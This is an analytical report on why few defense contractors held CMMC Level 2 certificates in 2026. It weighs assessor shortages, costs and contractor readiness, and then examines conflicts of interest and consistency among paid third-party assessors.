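In May 2026, six months after CMMC entered DoD contracts, roughly 1 percent of the companies that were supposed to get a Level 2 certificate had one. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) attributes this estimate to Payam Pourkhomami, chief executive of OSIbeyond, which is not a C3PAO. The estimate is about right, since C3PAOs had issued some 1,240 certificates by the end of April. That number is 1.2 percent of the 100,000 companies Pourkhomami had in mind, or 1.6 percent of the 80,000 that the DoD expects to need certification.

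The DoD suspended Phase 2 in July, citing prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors, according to Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026). Many defenders of the program instead blame the contractors, saying that most had never met the 110 requirements and would have failed. These explanations can be roughly tested. If assessors were scarce, C3PAOs would be fully booked and the number of new certificates would level off. If the assessment fee were the obstacle, contractors would complain about it more than about other costs. If contractors were unready, many would drop out before or during an assessment.

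### Certificates and assessors through August 2026

GAO obtained the December figures in the table from DoD officials. The April figures come from Summit 7's *The Numbers Behind CMMC Assessment Capacity* (2026) and the June figures from its *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026). In both episodes, the compliance firm discusses the Cyber AB's monthly counts. Host gives the number of C3PAOs in May, and the Cyber AB gave the August figures in its response to the DoD. The certificate totals for October and May follow from Summit 7's figures by subtraction.

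| Date | C3PAOs | Certified assessors | Lead assessors among them | Level 2 certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | | | | 452 |
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | 290 | |
| April 2026 | | 766 | 489 | About 1,240 |
| May 2026 | 103 | | | 1,438 |
| June 2026 | | 1,013 | 596 | 1,717 |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | | About 2,000 |

From December to August, the number of C3PAOs grew by about a fifth and the number of assessors by about three quarters, so the average firm had more assessors to send. The supply of future assessors also grew, from 1,339 certified professionals in December to more than 2,000 in August.

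C3PAOs issued between 125 and 180 certificates a month from January to April, about 200 in May and 279 in June. By August, about 2.5 percent of the expected 80,000 companies had a certificate.

That is a small share, but the DoD had not planned for a larger one. According to Summit 7, the program rule projected 517 Level 2 certifications in the first year of the rollout. C3PAOs issued 1,265 in the first eight months, more than twice as many. Most contracts did not require a certificate during Phase 1, so many of the 98 or 99 percent without one had no immediate need for it, although CSIS notes that some program offices had begun to ask for one in 2026.

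Contractors also had a reason to wait, because a three-year certificate obtained in November 2025 but not needed until November 2026 would go unused for a third of its term. Those who waited did not necessarily lack money, adequate security or access to an assessor.

DoD purchasing staff were also only beginning to learn about the program. GAO found that 267 of them had completed the introductory online course on CMMC by September 2025. The CMMC program office thought it would help if about 113,000 took it within a year of the program's start. Officials who don't know how to choose a CMMC level are unlikely to ask for certificates before they have to.

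### The supply of assessors in 2026

GAO reported in March 2026 that the DoD had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, though the report is often cited as evidence that a shortage existed. GAO compared the DoD's planning documents with seven elements of a comprehensive strategy, such as goals, resources and responsibilities. The DoD had addressed six elements but only partially addressed the seventh, outside factors that could keep the program from meeting its goals. One of those factors was whether the private sector could supply enough assessors.

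DoD officials told GAO that they hadn't assessed and documented these factors because the factors were outside the department's control. They also said they didn't know they needed to. GAO replied that factors outside a program's control are a main reason to plan, and that the DoD's own risk management guide calls for contingency plans in such cases. The DoD agreed to document the factors and develop ways to deal with them, and four months later it suspended Phase 2.

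The program office had told GAO that it could manage a shortage by waiving the assessment requirement. GAO had three objections:

- A waiver allows one purchase to go ahead but does nothing about the shortage itself.
- The DoD's waiver memo, from January 2025, says that waivers are not appropriate when cleared defense contractors (companies approved for classified work) must perform the contract. Their subcontractors would still need the CMMC status that matches the information they receive, even if no assessor were available.
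- Frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program.

GAO did not estimate how many assessments the existing workforce could complete. Summit 7 did, in July 2026, using the June figures:

1. A team consists of a lead assessor and one other certified assessor. It completes two assessments a month, allowing for vacations, scheduling problems and other delays.
2. A separate assessor checks the quality of the work and can review four assessments a month. Each team therefore needs half of a reviewer's time, which brings the total to 2.5 assessors per team.
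3. Dividing 1,013 assessors by 2.5 gives 405 possible teams.
4. Summit 7 assumes that half of the assessors are not actively doing assessments, which leaves 202 teams. At two assessments each, they could complete about 405 a month.

C3PAOs issued 279 certificates that month, or 69 percent of this estimated capacity. Summit 7 estimates that they had capacity for 2,487 assessments from November 2025 to June 2026 and used about half of it.

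The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Two months earlier, the same firm had assumed that a team needs three assessors and completes one assessment a week. With half of the assessors active, the April workforce could have completed 512 assessments a month. Under the June method, the same workforce could have completed only about 306. Both numbers are above the actual output in April, but the difference shows how little anyone knows about how much assessors work.

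Summit 7 also compares possible assessments with certificates issued, but a failed assessment takes up a team's time without producing a certificate. If C3PAOs conducted 340 assessments in June and 61 companies failed, they were using 84 percent of the estimated capacity. Large networks also take longer to assess than small ones, so an average of two assessments a month may be too high for some teams and too low for others.

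Summit 7 sells compliance services to defense contractors, so the conclusion that contractors need to prepare better is good for its business. But its assumption that half of all assessors are inactive seems cautious. Assessors issued 279 certificates in June, so their capacity was at least that high. If only a quarter of them had been active, with each team doing two assessments a month, they could have completed only about 203.

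The evidence on waiting times is thin. Experts told Host in May that contractors faced long waits, and that more assessors would shorten them and lower fees. Summit 7 said that many C3PAOs had open dates and that some were advertising them. Both may be true, since a contractor can wait months for a well-known firm while a newer one has open dates. But the number of certificates rose by about 40 percent from May to June, which would have been difficult if C3PAOs had been fully booked in May.

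Some of the argument also comes from confusing firms with people. The experts in Host's article wanted thousands of third-party assessors instead of "around 100", but that figure is the number of C3PAOs, which are firms. Between them, they already had access to several hundred individual assessors. A C3PAO can hire more assessors, so the number of firms is a poor measure of capacity.

### Demand at full rollout

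The case for a future shortage is much stronger. If 80,000 contractors each need an assessment every three years, C3PAOs must complete about 2,200 a month (80,000 ÷ 36). Pourkhomami's figure of 100,000 companies would raise that to about 2,800.

The DoD expected to reach high volumes gradually. The table shows its projections, as Summit 7 reports them, and the steady demand from 80,000 contractors.

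| Period | Assessments a year | Average a month |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, from November 2025 | 517 | 43 |
| Phase 2, from November 2026 | 2,599 | 217 |
| Phase 3, from November 2027 | 8,666 | 722 |
| The DoD's estimate for the mature program | 16,610 | 1,384 |
| 80,000 contractors, each assessed every three years | 26,667 | 2,222 |

Summit 7's estimate of 405 assessments a month is nearly twice the DoD's projection for Phase 2, but only a little over half of what Phase 3 would require and less than a fifth of the steady demand. C3PAOs could therefore have free dates in June 2026 and still be far too few for the full program.

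The DoD's figure of 16,610 a year is probably too low for the long run, because at that rate C3PAOs could keep only about 50,000 companies certified at a time. The projection may count first certifications and leave out renewals. *DoD Responses to Public Comment* supports this explanation. It discusses an estimate of 10,942 Level 2 certification assessments a year and refers to averages over a seven-year period. Seven years at that rate would total about 76,600 assessments, almost exactly the program rule's estimate of how many companies would need a C3PAO. So the DoD seems to have spread companies' first assessments over seven years, although those certified early would need renewal before that period ended.

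How many assessors the steady demand would require depends on how many of them work and how fast.

| Assumption | Monthly capacity with June's 1,013 assessors | Assessors needed for 2,222 a month |
|---|---|---|
| June method, half of assessors active | 405 | 5,556 |
| June method, all active | 810 | 2,778 |
| April method, half active | 675 | 3,333 |
| April method, all active | 1,351 | 1,667 |

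The program's 1,100 assessors in August 2026 would not be enough even under the most optimistic assumptions. Under Summit 7's more cautious assumptions, the program would need five times as many.

The workforce was growing, though, gaining 380 assessors between December 2025 and June 2026, or about 63 a month. At that pace, there would be about 2,800 by November 2028. That would just about cover the steady demand if every assessor were active. If only half were, they could complete about 1,100 assessments a month, which is below even the DoD's estimate for the mature program. Summit 7 and the Cyber AB both expect the supply to be sufficient in time, and the Cyber AB expects this by the end of 2028. Both have an interest in the program continuing, but the forecast is reasonable if growth speeds up or most certified assessors do assessments.

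A shortage could also have come much sooner, because contractors do not spread their applications evenly over the year. If 5 percent of the 80,000 companies, or 4,000, had waited until August 2026 to try to get certified before the November deadline, the last of them would not have been assessed until June 2027, at 405 assessments a month. The DoD had reason to worry about such a rush, even though there was no sign of a general shortage in June.

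The market may also lose capacity during the suspension. Assessors who cannot find work will take other jobs, and their skills are in demand elsewhere. If the DoD restarts Phase 2 after a long break, it may have fewer assessors than in August 2026 and more companies that need them at once. Redspin sells CMMC services, yet its *Reforming CMMC RFI*, a response to the DoD, commends the pause and agrees that the present model does not scale to more than 100,000 companies. The firm still wants some independent verification, but with less paperwork and more attention to whether security measures work.

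### What certification costs

Published estimates of what Level 2 costs a small company range from about $31,000 to $594,000, mostly because they measure different things. CSIS compiles the three main figures.

| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $31,000 | DoD | The fee that a small company pays the C3PAO |
| About $102,000 | DoD | The same fee, plus the company's own preparation, documentation and participation, and the affirmation |
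| Up to about $594,000 | Small Business Administration | Total costs, which can include new systems, security staff and repairs to a deficient network |

The DoD's estimate assumes that the company already meets the 110 requirements. That is legally defensible because the requirements are older than CMMC, but a company that never met them still has to pay to meet them. It may need encryption, login tools, a separate network for CUI, cloud hosting and staff to run them, and many of these expenses recur every year.

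The assessor's fee is about 5 percent of the highest total. If the Small Business Administration's figure includes everything in the DoD's, then about $492,000 of the $594,000, or 83 percent, goes toward meeting the requirements rather than proving compliance. That share would be smaller for a company with less to fix, since $594,000 is an upper figure. For a company that already complies, nearly all of the cost is the assessment and the preparation for it. The DoD CIO's *CMMC FAQs* lists a company's existing cybersecurity as one of the main factors in the cost, along with its CMMC level, the complexity of its network, and supply and demand.

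Even $102,000 is a serious expense for a company with little defense work. Spread over the three years of a certificate, it comes to $34,000 a year. A machine shop that sells the DoD $400,000 worth of parts a year at an 8 percent profit margin earns $32,000 on them, so it would lose money by getting certified, even if its network already met every requirement. A company with $5 million in defense sales and the same margin would spend less than a tenth of its profit. Small businesses may decide that assessment and certification cost too much and stop working for the DoD, which GAO lists as another outside risk to the program.

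Some companies can recover part of the money. A contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge allowable cybersecurity costs to the government. A contractor with fixed-price contracts has to include those costs in future bids, and it recovers nothing if the bids lose. CSIS reports that industry asked the DoD to state that the costs of reassessment and recertification would be reimbursable, but the DoD declined.

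In its paperwork estimate, the DoD put the average burden of a Level 2 certification assessment at about 526 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work for one person. A self-assessment covers the same objectives and also takes time, so the suspension saves a contractor the $31,000 fee but only some of the other $71,000 in the DoD's estimate.

### The cost drivers contractors named

In the 997 summarized responses to the DoD's request for information, respondents frequently complained about costs from software licensing, specialized systems, documentation, and uncertainty about what information they had to protect, according to Hive Systems. Some also named the cost of third-party assessments.

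The Hive Systems findings are limited evidence against the assessment fee as the main obstacle. Hive Systems does not say how many respondents named each cost, and nearly half of the responses came from outside the defense industrial base. DefenseScoop notes that some responses came from groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance. Most contractors had also never paid a C3PAO. They had already bought software and written security plans, but expected to pay the assessment fee later.

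The Cyber AB's response gives a more detailed picture of one small organization's costs. It listed five main burdens in securing its own network:

- It hired an outside company to manage its systems and security, because its own IT staff was too small to do the work alone.
- It bought licenses for Microsoft's high-security government cloud, which it calls "extremely expensive", and paid separately for the supporting computing environment.
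- It had to write and maintain a large collection of policies, inventories, diagrams and other documents.
- It paid for a practice assessment before DIBCAC's official one.
- It has to keep the network compliant, which means weekly log reviews, vulnerability scans, quarterly reviews of who has access, and updates to the security plan.

The practice assessment is the only listed cost that was clearly for outside checking. DIBCAC does not charge for its work, but the list would probably have included an assessor's fee if the Cyber AB had needed to hire a C3PAO.

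Documentation costs are hard to attribute to the standard or the assessment alone. The standard requires a good deal of documentation, but the Cyber AB says that organizations also write too much before an assessment out of caution, because nobody tells them how much detail is enough. Organizations have also been advised to use particular wording and formats to pass. An outside assessment can therefore raise a company's costs well beyond the fee, and some of the extra work does little for security.

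Some companies also pay to satisfy several regulators. Waldron (2026), writing to the DoD as president of a contractors' association, points to members in healthcare, where other cybersecurity rules already apply.

### How ready contractors were

Several C3PAOs told Summit 7 that between 25 and 40 percent of the companies that begin the certification process fail the readiness review before the assessment. These "false starts", as Summit 7 calls them, don't appear in any count of failed assessments because the assessments never take place.

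The range is informal, and Summit 7 does not say how many C3PAOs it asked, but the range fits the other numbers fairly well. If the 279 companies certified in June were the 60 to 75 percent who passed the readiness review, then 372 to 465 had applied and 93 to 186 were not ready. Summit 7 estimated that C3PAOs had unused capacity for about 126 assessments that month, so they would have been close to full if every applicant had been ready.

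Surveys cover more companies but are harder to interpret, since vendors sponsor nearly all of them and contractors rate themselves.

| Survey | Sponsor's business | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| RADICL, 2025 | Security services for defense contractors | 17 percent said they complied with Level 2, up from 11 percent a year earlier |
| Kiteworks and CyberSheath, August 2026 | Security products and compliance services | Contractors were more confident, but less able to prove their compliance |
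| Redspin, October 2026 | CMMC services | Most respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one |

Two results in RADICL's *DIB Cybersecurity Maturity Report 2025* (2025) give reason to distrust its survey. Twelve percent of respondents said they complied with Level 3, but as late as May 2026 DIBCAC had only "a few" Level 3 assessments on its schedule. The respondents may have meant that they believed they met the requirements, or they may have misunderstood the question, although 98 percent called themselves familiar or very familiar with CMMC. The share who said they had started the compliance process also fell, from 81 to 71 percent. Companies do not usually reverse that step, so the two years' samples probably differed.

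If the 17 percent were right about their compliance and the same share held across all 80,000 companies, about 13,600 contractors would have met the Level 2 requirements in 2025, but fewer than 500 had a certificate by the end of October. Either thousands of compliant companies saw no reason to get certified yet, or many of the 17 percent did not actually meet the requirements.

The surveys from August 2026 make the second possibility more likely. Kovacs says the Kiteworks and CyberSheath results consistently show confidence rising faster than the ability to back it up. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors' self-assessment scores had reached a record high while the contractors doubted them. A company has little to gain by saying in a survey that its score may be wrong, so the doubts are more informative than the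 scores.

The third survey was the first to ask what companies did after the suspension. Redspin (2026) presents the results as evidence of lasting commitment to cybersecurity, but acknowledges that some companies had paused their CMMC efforts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents already had Level 2 or were still working toward it, and that cybersecurity budgets were largely unchanged. Companies that answer a survey from a CMMC firm are probably more interested in certification than the average supplier. So the survey shows that many of these companies want a certificate even without a mandate, but it does not show that most of the defense industrial base is close to getting one.

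Free help exists, but most of it reaches few companies. GAO describes several government programs:

- Project Spectrum, a DoD service that offers training, tools and advisers to small and medium-sized companies, had 21,535 participants in July 2025.
- The National Security Agency's free cybersecurity services had about 1,600 participants in August 2025. They can help a company meet part of some requirements, such as those on risk assessment.
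- A pilot program for a shared secure cloud had 75 participants in July 2025. This kind of service would address one of the largest expenses that contractors name.

Training and advice can help a company write its security plan, but the company still has to pay for the cloud licenses and the staff. A small manufacturer can therefore know exactly what it has to do and still not be ready for years.

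### Which explanation fits best

The data favor a lack of readiness over the other two explanations, although part of the low count is due to timing. No general requirement for certification was in force, and C3PAOs were well ahead of the DoD's schedule. A large minority of the companies that sought certification could not pass the first review.

A shortage of assessors does not explain why so few contractors were certified in spring 2026. Certificates were increasing every month, C3PAOs reported free dates, and even cautious estimates put assessment capacity above the number of assessments being done. The DoD's concern about a future shortage was still reasonable, because the program needed several times as many assessors and the department had no documented plan for what to do if they didn't appear.

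Cost is harder to separate from readiness because it is often why a company is unready. A contractor that cannot afford encryption, monitoring and a separate network does not meet the requirements. The assessment fee probably kept out some companies with very small defense sales, but it is a small part of the total cost for a company that still has most of its security work to do. Dropping the assessment removes the fee, but any contractor that intends to comply must still pay for that work.

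The shortage of assessors was also hidden because so few contractors were ready to be assessed. If the 13,600 companies implied by RADICL's survey had really been compliant and had all applied in June 2026, C3PAOs would have needed almost three years to assess them at Summit 7's estimated rate. Any reform that helps contractors meet the requirements will increase the demand for assessors, so the DoD would have to add assessors at the same time or bring companies into the program in stages.

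## Whether paid assessors judge independently and consistently

Recruiting more assessors would help the Department of Defense (DoD) only if they judge contractors' networks correctly. A C3PAO has a financial reason to be generous, because the company it judges also chose it and pays its fee. In the program rule, the DoD told contractors that they could "shop for" a C3PAO on the Marketplace.

### What a C3PAO gains and risks by being lenient

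An assessor can be lenient without lying. Suppose a manufacturer has a written policy for disabling unused accounts. One assessor reads the policy, asks the administrator about it and moves on. Another asks for the list of accounts and finds three that belong to people who left last year. Assessors don't have to use every method on every objective, so both can say they followed the procedure.

A contractor that expects trouble would prefer the first assessor, and a C3PAO with open dates to fill has some reason to become known for that style. Summit 7 estimated that C3PAOs were using about half of their capacity even before the suspension. Since July, more than 100 firms have been competing for companies that want a certificate the DoD may not require.

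Assessors also have some incentive to be strict. A contractor that fails may pay for a second assessment, possibly by the same firm. Some contractors want a demanding assessor, because the affirmation that a company official signs afterwards can expose the company to liability under the False Claims Act. But even an easily obtained certificate may help a company argue that it acted in good faith.

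A C3PAO that is caught being lenient could lose its authorization. The roughly 2,000 certificates issued by August 2026 come to about 18 for each of the 110 firms. If losing authorization costs a firm 18 future fees, bending the rules to keep one client loses money on average once the chance of being caught and removed exceeds 1 in 18. This estimate is crude because it ignores the firm's other business and its assessors' ethics, but it gives a sense of how much checking the system needs.

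DIBCAC's re-checks probably fall short of that. Even if it did 100 inspections a year, all of them on certified companies, it would reach only 1 in 20 of them. The contractor also bears the consequences of an override. The C3PAO would suffer only if the Cyber AB concluded that the firm had done something wrong and not merely missed something.

C3PAOs could also be liable under the False Claims Act, because it covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. A firm that certified a network it knew to be deficient would be an obvious candidate for such a suit. No case appears to have tested this yet.

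### The rules on conflicts of interest

Many firms that assess contractors also sell them advice. August Schell's *CMMC Compliance & Mission Assurance* (2026) describes the firm as both an authorized C3PAO and a registered practitioner organization, the program's label for consulting firms. Under section 170.13 of the rule, as published by eCFR, individual certified professionals likewise advise clients and may join assessment teams.

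The main safeguard bars assessors from assessing their own consulting clients for three years. This requirement is in section 170.8 of the program rule, which lists what the Cyber AB must include in its conflict-of-interest policy, Code of Professional Conduct and ethics policy. The CMMC program office must approve all three. The table sets out the main provisions of section 170.8 and the provision on quality reviewers in section 170.9, as published in the eCFR.

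| Who | What the rules require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| C3PAOs, assessors and certified professionals | They may not take part in assessing a company that they helped prepare for any CMMC assessment within three years | Consulting after the assessment, and assessing the client once three years have passed |
| The Cyber AB's employees, directors and committee members | They must disclose any actual, potential or perceived conflict to the program office in writing, and stay out of CMMC work for a year after leaving | Whether a sitting director may own a CMMC consulting firm |
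| Quality reviewers | They must be certified assessors from outside the assessment team | They work for the firm whose results they review |
| Everyone in the program | They must avoid activities that could create an actual or perceived conflict, and report results objectively and completely | Which referral arrangements count as a conflict |

The Code also forbids people to exaggerate their credentials or services or cheat on the program's exams. The ethics policy requires them to report a conviction for fraud or a similar crime within 30 days. The Cyber AB published an early version of the Code around the time of its November 2020 contract. Friedman reported that it had procedures for complaints, investigations, corrective action and appeals, and a separate code for directors. The current version took effect with the program rule, according to The Cyber AB's *CMMC Reaches Significant Program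 Milestone Today* (2024).

A C3PAO is supposed to deal with conflicts of interest before it signs a contract, as a preliminary step in the official assessment procedure, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Section 170.9 of the eCFR also requires each C3PAO to keep a record of its consulting clients for six years, so an investigator can compare that list with the firm's assessments.

Quality review matters more now that the C3PAO issues the certificate itself. Under the first version of CMMC, the accreditation body would have received the assessor's results and made the final decision, as Mallory explained in *CMMC-AB code of professional conduct* (2021). A reviewer inside the firm can catch a missing document or a careless team, but is less likely to resist the firm's owners if they want to keep a large client happy.

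Appeals can't fill this gap because they correct only wrongful failures. A contractor that receives a certificate it didn't deserve won't appeal it.

### Renewals, practice assessments and referrals

The three-year bar lasts as long as a certificate. If a consulting firm finishes preparing a manufacturer in March 2027 and a different C3PAO certifies the manufacturer that June, the certificate runs until June 2030, but the firm's bar ends in March 2030. The firm can therefore carry out the renewal assessment, and may be judging a security plan that it wrote.

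The original C3PAO has its own reason to be lenient, since it would like to do the renewal. Sections 170.8 and 170.9 don't limit how many times in a row a firm may assess the same company. An assessor who knows the network works faster, but familiarity also makes it harder to report an awkward finding.

Section 170.8 also doesn't specify whether a practice assessment counts as consulting. It probably should count, since a company that learns exactly what it would fail has received useful advice, even if nobody tells it how to fix the problem. KLC Consulting's *C3PAO CMMC Assessment Services* advertises both official assessments and mock ones, in which an assessor reports on the client's strengths and weaknesses. The firm may well keep the two groups of clients separate, and nothing suggests that it breaks the rules.

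Referrals are probably the larger gap. A contractor needs a C3PAO once every three years, while a consultant with 20 defense clients can recommend one 20 times. The C3PAO therefore has more reason to please the consultant than any single contractor. Two firms could also assess companies the other has prepared without breaking the three-year bar. The general duty to avoid perceived conflicts might cover such an arrangement, but someone would first have to notice it. Firms have many potential partners. The Cyber AB's *Statement on the Department of War's Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* counts 400 registered practitioner organizations alongside the 110 C3PAOs.

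Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020 should help keep assessors impartial, because the standard requires inspection bodies to continually identify risks to their impartiality. For now, that job falls mostly to the Cyber AB, which had its own conflict-of-interest problems in its first two years.

### The accreditation body's early disputes

In 2020 the accreditation body briefly advertised a "Partner Program" on its website. Companies could pay between $5,000 and $500,000 for the body to promote them as leaders in cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *CMMC board offers questionable 'partner program,' but quickly backtracks*. The program had five tiers, with 50 places at the lowest and three at the highest, so those two tiers alone could have brought in $1.75 million. The benefits included a higher listing on the marketplace where contractors look for assessors, as Inside Cybersecurity reported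 in *CMMC accreditation body removes information on sponsorships, prompting DOD response on 'transparency'*.

The sponsorship plan created a clear conflict of interest, because the body would have taken large sums from companies whose applications it had to judge and given them an advantage over firms that didn't pay. The body removed the page almost immediately. Katie Arrington, who ran CMMC for the DoD, wrote that the department could not condone sponsorships, and a spokeswoman said the DoD had not known about the plan. Two people familiar with the matter told FedScoop that the full board had not known either. Robert Metzger, a procurement lawyer, attributed the plan to inexperience more than bad faith.

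The chairman, Ty Schieber, and the head of communications, Mark Berman, left soon afterwards. FedScoop's *CMMC board ousts chairman and other top member* reports that people familiar with the events described a tense vote to remove them, but the DoD insisted they had left "of their own accord". Relations with the department were also uncomfortably close. Schieber had previously worked with Arrington and donated to her 2018 campaign for Congress, although both denied that this had anything to do with his position.

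The next dispute was about directors with their own businesses. Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) reported that Regan Edens, a director, had appeared in a vendor's promotional interview that mentioned his role on the board. Edens also ran a CMMC consulting firm, which described the vendor as a partner. He called the mention an honest mistake and said the board's policy did not prohibit it. The new chairman, Karlton Johnson, said one such promotion had not met the body's ethical standards.

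Leslie Weinstein, a consultant, told Nextgov why this mattered for assessments. A company that hires a director as its consultant may get inside information. If the company later has a dispute with its C3PAO, it also knows someone with power over the C3PAO's future. Weinstein had recently joined HITRUST, which does similar accreditation work and might have wanted the role, but the argument is sound regardless.

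According to Weinstein, directors at the time could not become C3PAOs for two years but could still work as CMMC consultants. The cooling-off period is now only one year but covers more kinds of work. Section 170.8 is stricter about former directors than sitting ones. Sitting directors must disclose their conflicts, and the Cyber AB must have a plan to reduce the risks, but the section does not expressly ban them from owning a consulting firm.

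In these episodes, reporters and competitors found problems that the DoD had missed. The episodes aren't evidence that C3PAOs pass companies that should fail. They happened more than five years ago and involved a volunteer board that was setting up a new organization.

### The 2025 audit and the discipline of assessors

The DoD Inspector General's January 2025 audit is the most thorough outside examination of how firms become C3PAOs. It covers whether the firms were qualified but does not evaluate whether their judgments were right.

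Two of the gaps the auditors found in the files of the 11 sampled firms bear directly on independence. Signed agreements and codes of conduct were missing, and the auditors pointed out that without them the Cyber AB could not enforce the termination of a firm that broke their terms. The Cyber AB also had not checked whether some quality leads were certified, because it did not think the job required technical skills. A reviewer without those skills could check that a report was complete but would struggle to tell whether an assessor had accepted poor evidence.

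The auditors made ten recommendations, and the DoD agreed only in part. It reported that every authorized firm had now supplied the signed documents, and it planned contract changes that would make C3PAOs report changes in their status. On verifying staff, the DoD said it could not force C3PAOs to hire permanent employees. The auditors fairly replied that they had instead asked for proof that the people named on an application worked for the firm in those roles.

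When the report came out, one recommendation was closed, four were agreed but unfinished, and five were still in dispute. A government oversight page for the DoD Inspector General's report listed eight as open in April 2026, including the central one, that the DoD check for itself whether firms meet every requirement before the Cyber AB authorizes them. The inspector general closes a recommendation only after seeing documents, so the DoD may have made changes that the page doesn't yet show. Still, 15 months is a long time to leave the question unsettled while C3PAOs issue certificates.

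There appears to be no public record of a C3PAO or certified assessor being suspended or losing authorization or certification over a biased or careless assessment. This could mean that such assessments are rare, that the Cyber AB hasn't looked hard, that it deals with cases privately, or that the program is too young, since C3PAOs could not begin certification assessments until January 2, 2025. The rule requires the Cyber AB to report its investigations to the DoD but does not require it to publish them. A firm that lost its authorization would presumably be dropped from the public list of C3PAOs without any explanation for the contractors it had certified.

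Publishing outcomes would have very little downside. Even without names, they would show contractors and assessors what conduct the Cyber AB punishes, and outsiders could judge whether it punishes any.

### How often assessors agree

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often two C3PAOs reach the same result on the same network, or how often DIBCAC agrees with a C3PAO. The joint assessments before 2025 can't be used to measure agreement between DIBCAC and C3PAOs because the two teams worked together.

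However, in its August 2026 response to the DoD, even The Cyber AB, which supervises C3PAOs, lists "inconsistent conformity interpretations" among the problems it wants to reduce.

The Cyber AB says the rule doesn't explain well enough how to tell a cloud service from other outside providers. Two assessors could therefore judge the same contractor's network differently, because only an assessor who considers the provider a cloud service will ask for proof of FedRAMP approval or its equivalent.

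Complaints are a poor guide to leniency, however, because contractors object when an assessor demands more than they expected but not when one demands less. Even if most assessors were lenient, most complaints might still be about strict ones.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the three DIBCAC assessments that the inspector general's auditors attended. Each assessment covered 110 requirements, so DIBCAC made 330 judgments. The auditors disagreed with two, an agreement rate of 99.4 percent. But a company must meet every requirement to become a C3PAO, so by the auditors' judgment, two of the three companies should have failed.

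In the case contested by DIBCAC's parent agency, the assessors hadn't looked for a process to disable inactive group accounts, which several people share, because they regarded such accounts as prohibited. The auditors found no such prohibition in NIST's standard or DoD guidance. The assessors were government employees with no paying client, so money cannot explain the disagreement. Three assessments is a very small sample, and the auditors sat in on the assessors' interviews, which probably made agreement more likely than between two separate teams.

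Assessors can agree at a high rate on each requirement and still reach different certification decisions, because 63 of the 110 requirements are not allowed in a remediation plan and failing any one of them can decide the outcome. The table shows what would happen if two assessors examined the same network and their disagreements fell at random.

| Agreement on each requirement | Chance of identical results on all 110 | Chance of at least one disagreement among the 63 |
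|---|---|---|
| 98% | 11% | 72% |
| 99% | 33% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 6% |

The first figure in the second row is 0.99 to the 110th power, and the last is 1 minus 0.99 to the 63rd power. So two assessors who agree 99 percent of the time on each requirement would disagree, on nearly half of all networks, about at least one requirement that could make the company lose its certificate.

Real disagreements probably cluster around a few difficult requirements, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, rather than occurring at random. Two assessors would rarely disagree about whether a building has locks. The table is therefore too pessimistic for a company with a simple network and clear records. Companies can also supply missing evidence before the findings become final, so assessors have a chance to settle doubtful points. But the calculation explains why contractors may find the process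 arbitrary even when assessors are competent and honest.

The DoD already has data that could show some of these differences. For every assessment, the C3PAO must upload its name, each assessor's name and the result for each objective, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. An analyst could check whether a firm almost never fails anyone, or whether an assessor marks a particular objective "not met" far more often than colleagues do.

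Those comparisons could give reason to suspect a firm of leniency but would rarely settle the matter. If one assessment in ten ended in failure, a firm with 18 assessments would have a 15 percent chance of recording no failures by luck alone, so about 16 of the 110 firms would have perfect records without being lenient. A firm may also have few failures because it turns away unready companies at the first review, as it should. Someone has to re-examine a company's network to find out whether it deserved its certificate.

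### An experiment with auditors' pay

Environmental regulators have faced the same problem, and researchers tested a solution in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants there that could cause serious pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As with CMMC, the auditors needed official approval, and the plants chose and paid them.

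The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system, which made four changes at once, and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Usual system in Gujarat | Experimental system | CMMC Level 2 certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The contractor |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee | The contractor, at a negotiated price |
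| Re-checks | No systematic program | Independent staff repeat a random sample of readings | DIBCAC may inspect, but not on a random schedule |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year | None |

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers had independent engineers take measurements at plants in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. The independent engineers found that 59 percent did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

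Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants where the new rules applied, which rules out the idea that the experiment simply attracted better people. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the improvement at the worst polluters.

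This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can affect what they report. Official approval was not enough to keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and CMMC puts most of its effort into approving assessors.

The effect found in Gujarat may not be the same size in CMMC, so it would be wrong to infer that half of all CMMC certificates are false. Audit prices in Gujarat were so low that some auditors could hardly have paid for proper measurements, while a C3PAO charges a small company around $31,000. C3PAOs are also subject to the False Claims Act and background checks, and a government team sometimes inspects their clients.

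Emissions are also easier to check than security. An engineer can measure emissions with a probe in a chimney, but a CMMC assessor has to judge whether a company's procedure meets a written requirement. An accuracy bonus needs a correct answer to compare against, and the dispute over group accounts suggests that even the DoD's own experts sometimes lack one. A badly designed bonus could encourage C3PAOs to guess what DIBCAC would conclude, or to fail companies whenever they were in doubt.

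The experiment also tested the four changes together, so the DoD can't reliably tell from it which one to copy. The changes would differ greatly in cost and difficulty.

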